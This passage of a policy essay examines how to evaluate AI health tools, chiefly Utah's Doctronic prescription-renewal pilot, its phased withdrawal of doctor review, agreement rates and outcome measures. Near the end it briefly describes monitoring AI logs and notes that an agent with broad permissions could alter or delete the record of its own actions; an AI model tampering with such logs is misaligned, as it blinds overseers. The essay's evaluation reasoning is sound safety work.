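The existing studies of outcomes don't settle the question for general chatbots. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. But the survey had no comparison group, and it couldn't include anyone who had died or had stopped using Replika because it made them feel worse. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that,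 among 210 adults, symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more with a purpose-built therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. That sample is far too small to show an effect on suicide attempts, and a chatbot designed for therapy may behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

A large chatbot company has enough users for a much bigger trial. Suppose 0.5% of people who discuss suicide with a chatbot attempt it within a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, a trial would need about 300,000 people in each group, and OpenAI's estimate implies twice that many users in a week. The trial could compare two reasonable ways of responding, so nobody would have to go without help. Finding out what happened next would be difficult because the company usually knows nothing about a user after the chat ends. Researchers would need consent to contact people or link their accounts to health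 records, and those who agreed might not be typical.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by limiting what a general system may do. Utah has tried this with Doctronic, whose health chatbot had already handled more than 14 million conversations. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but an agreement signed in October 2025 lets the chatbot renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The initial term was 12 months, and the service opened to patients in January 2026.

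A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, which holds records of dispensed medicines. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they are complicated or contradictory, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The chatbot is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

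The list covers common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and some blood thinners. The Utah office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, and the memorandum proposes that patients taking it have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

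The agreement withdraws doctors' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Utah later made the first step stricter. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to phase 2, and the office must approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's list, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. This is an improvement because, under the earlier rule, the 250 prescriptions could have been mostly for blood pressure, leaving the state with little evidence about blood thinners. But by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a dangerous error would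 still be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000.

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, when doctors were still checking everything. The figures below come from the state's data sheet, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and are converted to numbers per 100 requests.

| What happened | Per 100 requests |
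|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal | 72 |
| ...and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| ...and the first doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor approved | 4 |
| ...and neither doctor approved | 2 |
| The system passed the request to a doctor | 28 |
| ...and the doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 19 |
| ...and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. The higher figure is generous, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also read the 66 renewals that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some of them.

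In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told the Medical Licensing Board that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, and it rated the disagreements as generally low-risk. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors in the disputed cases typically wanted something more, such as a laboratory result. A disagreement therefore doesn't mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone.

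One benchmark in the Doctronic agreement is how often the system agrees with doctors, but no pass mark is set. Utah's later agreement with another company, Legion Health, sets one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's system must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. If the two companies count agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have fallen short.

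### What agreement with doctors leaves out

Agreement is a process measure: it shows how closely the system's decisions match doctors', not what happens to patients. It also depends on how easy the decisions are. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, doctors favoured renewal in about 74% of cases, and software that renewed everything would have agreed with them that often. Doctronic's system agreed with doctors in 85% of all cases, including renewals and referrals. That is about 0.61 on the scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, well above the 0.22 to 0.29 between the doctors who rated notes at Penda. But the Penda doctors worked independently, while Utah's knew what the system had decided.

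Public Citizen (2026), a consumer-advocacy group, warned the state that this kind of review can become "rubber-stamp approval". The concern is greater because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, but that figure doesn't show how many errors they missed. The state could find out by including fictitious cases with a planted error, such as a dangerous drug interaction, among the renewals they review and counting how many the doctors catch.

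Even a careful doctor can only judge the information that the chatbot has gathered. According to the memorandum, a full health record may also contain kidney tests, blood-pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a recent pregnancy. A hospital may have stopped a patient's drug last week while the pharmacy record still shows it as current. If the patient doesn't mention this, the system and the doctor will both make the wrong decision. In Kano, Nigeria, doctors who had examined the patients saw much less benefit from AI advice than doctors who, like Utah's reviewers, had read only the patients' records.

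Some harms would not appear in the decision. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, points out that doctors use an expiring prescription to get patients in for a check-up. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her concern that automatic renewal could remove this chance for preventive care. Suppose a woman who needs more blood-pressure tablets has a suspicious mole that her doctor would notice at a check-up. If the chatbot correctly renews her prescription instead, the record shows a success, although nobody has looked at the mole.

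The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) said that the pilot was tracking whether people took their medicines, as well as safety, access and cost. But none of the agreement's benchmarks measures patients' health, although it mentions an annual review of clinical outcomes in phase 3. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal that it "becomes aware" of, but it may not learn of a bad reaction if the patient goes to an emergency department. After about three months, the office reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit. It had scheduled most outcome measures for the later phases.

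That order is defensible, since a state should look for obvious danger before it studies benefits. But doctors checked every renewal in phase 1, so the absence of serious incidents shows only that the system and the doctors together were reasonably safe. It is little evidence about the safety of the system alone, which is what patients will rely on in phase 3.

### The dispute over the comparison

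In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and it argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and offered to go through the agreement and escalation rates with the Board.

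The Board compared the chatbot with a doctor who reassesses the patient properly. In its memorandum, the office compared it with what often happens in practice, where a busy clinician approves a queue of requests after a brief look, or a telehealth doctor renews a drug for a stranger. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. A similar choice arises with driverless cars, which can be compared with either careful or average drivers. The office's comparison is the right one for measuring the pilot's effect on Utah, provided it uses the care that these particular patients would otherwise have received. The office concedes in the memorandum that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

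For some patients the alternative is no medicine. The memorandum cites estimates that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to people not taking their medicines. Like the number of conversations about suicide, the second figure measures only how common a problem is. People also skip medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewal helps only when a prescription has expired. Nobody knows yet how many of Doctronic's users would have run out without it. The office warns of an unknown self-selection bias, since people who seek out a chatbot may be healthier or better organised, or may have more trouble getting care.

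The pilot has changed in response to criticism. Mello objected in March that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation, and the state had started one by the time the five-month results appeared. The office has also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list. In its memorandum, the office proposed asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill, and encouraging all patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth visit. Mello did not call for the pilot to end. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes her as saying that it deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand".

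### Ways to catch the unexpected

One remedy is to measure all deaths or hospital admissions, as well as the harm that the system is most likely to cause. In a trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, heart attack survivors took flecainide or a similar drug, which had suppressed their irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected this suppression to save lives, but 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Researchers who counted only irregular heartbeats would have judged the drugs a success.

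All-cause outcomes capture harms that nobody predicted, but they also include many events unrelated to the system. Suppose 2% of patients go into hospital within three months of a renewal. Detecting a rise to 2.2% would take about 80,000 patients in each group. A more direct outcome needs far fewer. If 20% of patients normally go without their medicine for a week or more, about 900 in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 15%. Utah could measure both, using the gaps in treatment to look for a benefit and the admissions to rule out a large unexpected harm. Neither would reveal harm to people other than the patients, such as the person a false police tip might have named.

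Finding that kind of harm requires looking at what the system did. Reviewers can read a random sample of its logs and look for any action the user hadn't requested, as well as known errors. Random samples are good for estimating how common a problem is, but they easily miss rare ones. If a system takes five harmful actions in a month and reviewers read 10% of its logs, the upper end of the range in Utah's phase 3, they have a 41% chance of seeing at least one. At 5%, the chance is 23%. Software can screen the remaining logs for suspicious cases, and Doctronic's proposal has a language model review every conversation. The screening model may fail to recognize the same harms as the first model, so people still need to read some of the logs it classifies as harmless.

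Logs are useful only if the AI system can't interfere with them. An agent with broad permissions on a computer may be able to change or delete the record of its own actions, so the recording has to run on a system that the agent has no permission to change.

A staged release can supply the missing comparison if the company keeps a holdout group, a random share of eligible people who don't get the system at first. Utah's pilot reduces supervision in phases, but everyone who qualifies can use the chatbot, so it has no holdout group. It could create one by sending a random tenth of applicants to a free telehealth visit instead. This would be much easier to justify than withholding a sepsis alert, because patients in the holdout would still get a renewal, and from a doctor. However, a trial that holds out only one patient in ten needs about 2.8 times as many patients in total to be as precise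 as one that splits them equally.

Holdouts work less well for general chatbots. Someone who doesn't get a new feature from one company can open a rival's app, so the comparison group may be using something very similar. A company can still hold back a new version from some users to compare it with the old one, but that would not show whether people are better off with chatbots than without them.

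Outside researchers also need data on how people use these systems. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its estimate of conversations about suicide, because only OpenAI has the conversations and the software that classified them. Companies could publish counts of users, tasks and permissions to show exposure without revealing what anyone had said. Checking how a company classifies conversations is harder, because researchers have to read some of them, and people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a stranger. Approved researchers could do this on the company's premises, with names removed and users' consent where possible. Utah has taken a step in this direction with its newer pilots, in which AI may diagnose and treat a few conditions. The office says that outside auditors and academic health organisations review the pilots' decision logs with identifying details removed.

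### A general system with one fixed job

Some of these difficulties disappear if a general system is used for only one task. Utah's office says it started with refills because "the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state plainly." On this view, it doesn't matter that the model could also write poetry or plan a holiday. A renewal service has a natural unit of exposure, the renewal, and a clear comparison, the other ways people renew their prescriptions, so researchers could evaluate it like any other medical device.

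The Penda trial is good evidence for this view. AI Consult runs on a general model, but researchers were able to test it with an ordinary randomised trial. Choosing which outcome to measure was difficult, but a trial of a new blood test used on every patient would have had the same problem.

The argument depends on whether the limits hold. Doctronic's approved list is a strong limit if separate software blocks every other drug, whatever the chatbot writes. An instruction to the model not to prescribe other drugs would be much weaker, because language models don't always follow instructions. An outside team that tried to make Doctronic's system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops would prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

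Patients can also raise any subject in conversation, even when the system's actions are restricted. A patient who wants to renew an antidepressant may mention that they are thinking of suicide, and responding to that would matter more than making the correct decision about the prescription. Legion's agreement requires its system to pass such patients to a clinician immediately. An evaluation of either service should therefore cover what happened in these conversations as well as whether the renewals were right.

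Companies also tend to expand what their systems do, which Mello calls "scope creep". Doctronic has said that it hopes to add injectable drugs once its system has proved safe. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz describes a future in which the company's AI also orders tests and analyses the results. Each would be a new task with its own possible harms, and a bigger change than most software updates. A trial showing that the chatbot can safely renew blood-pressure tablets would not show that it can safely decide who needs a kidney test.
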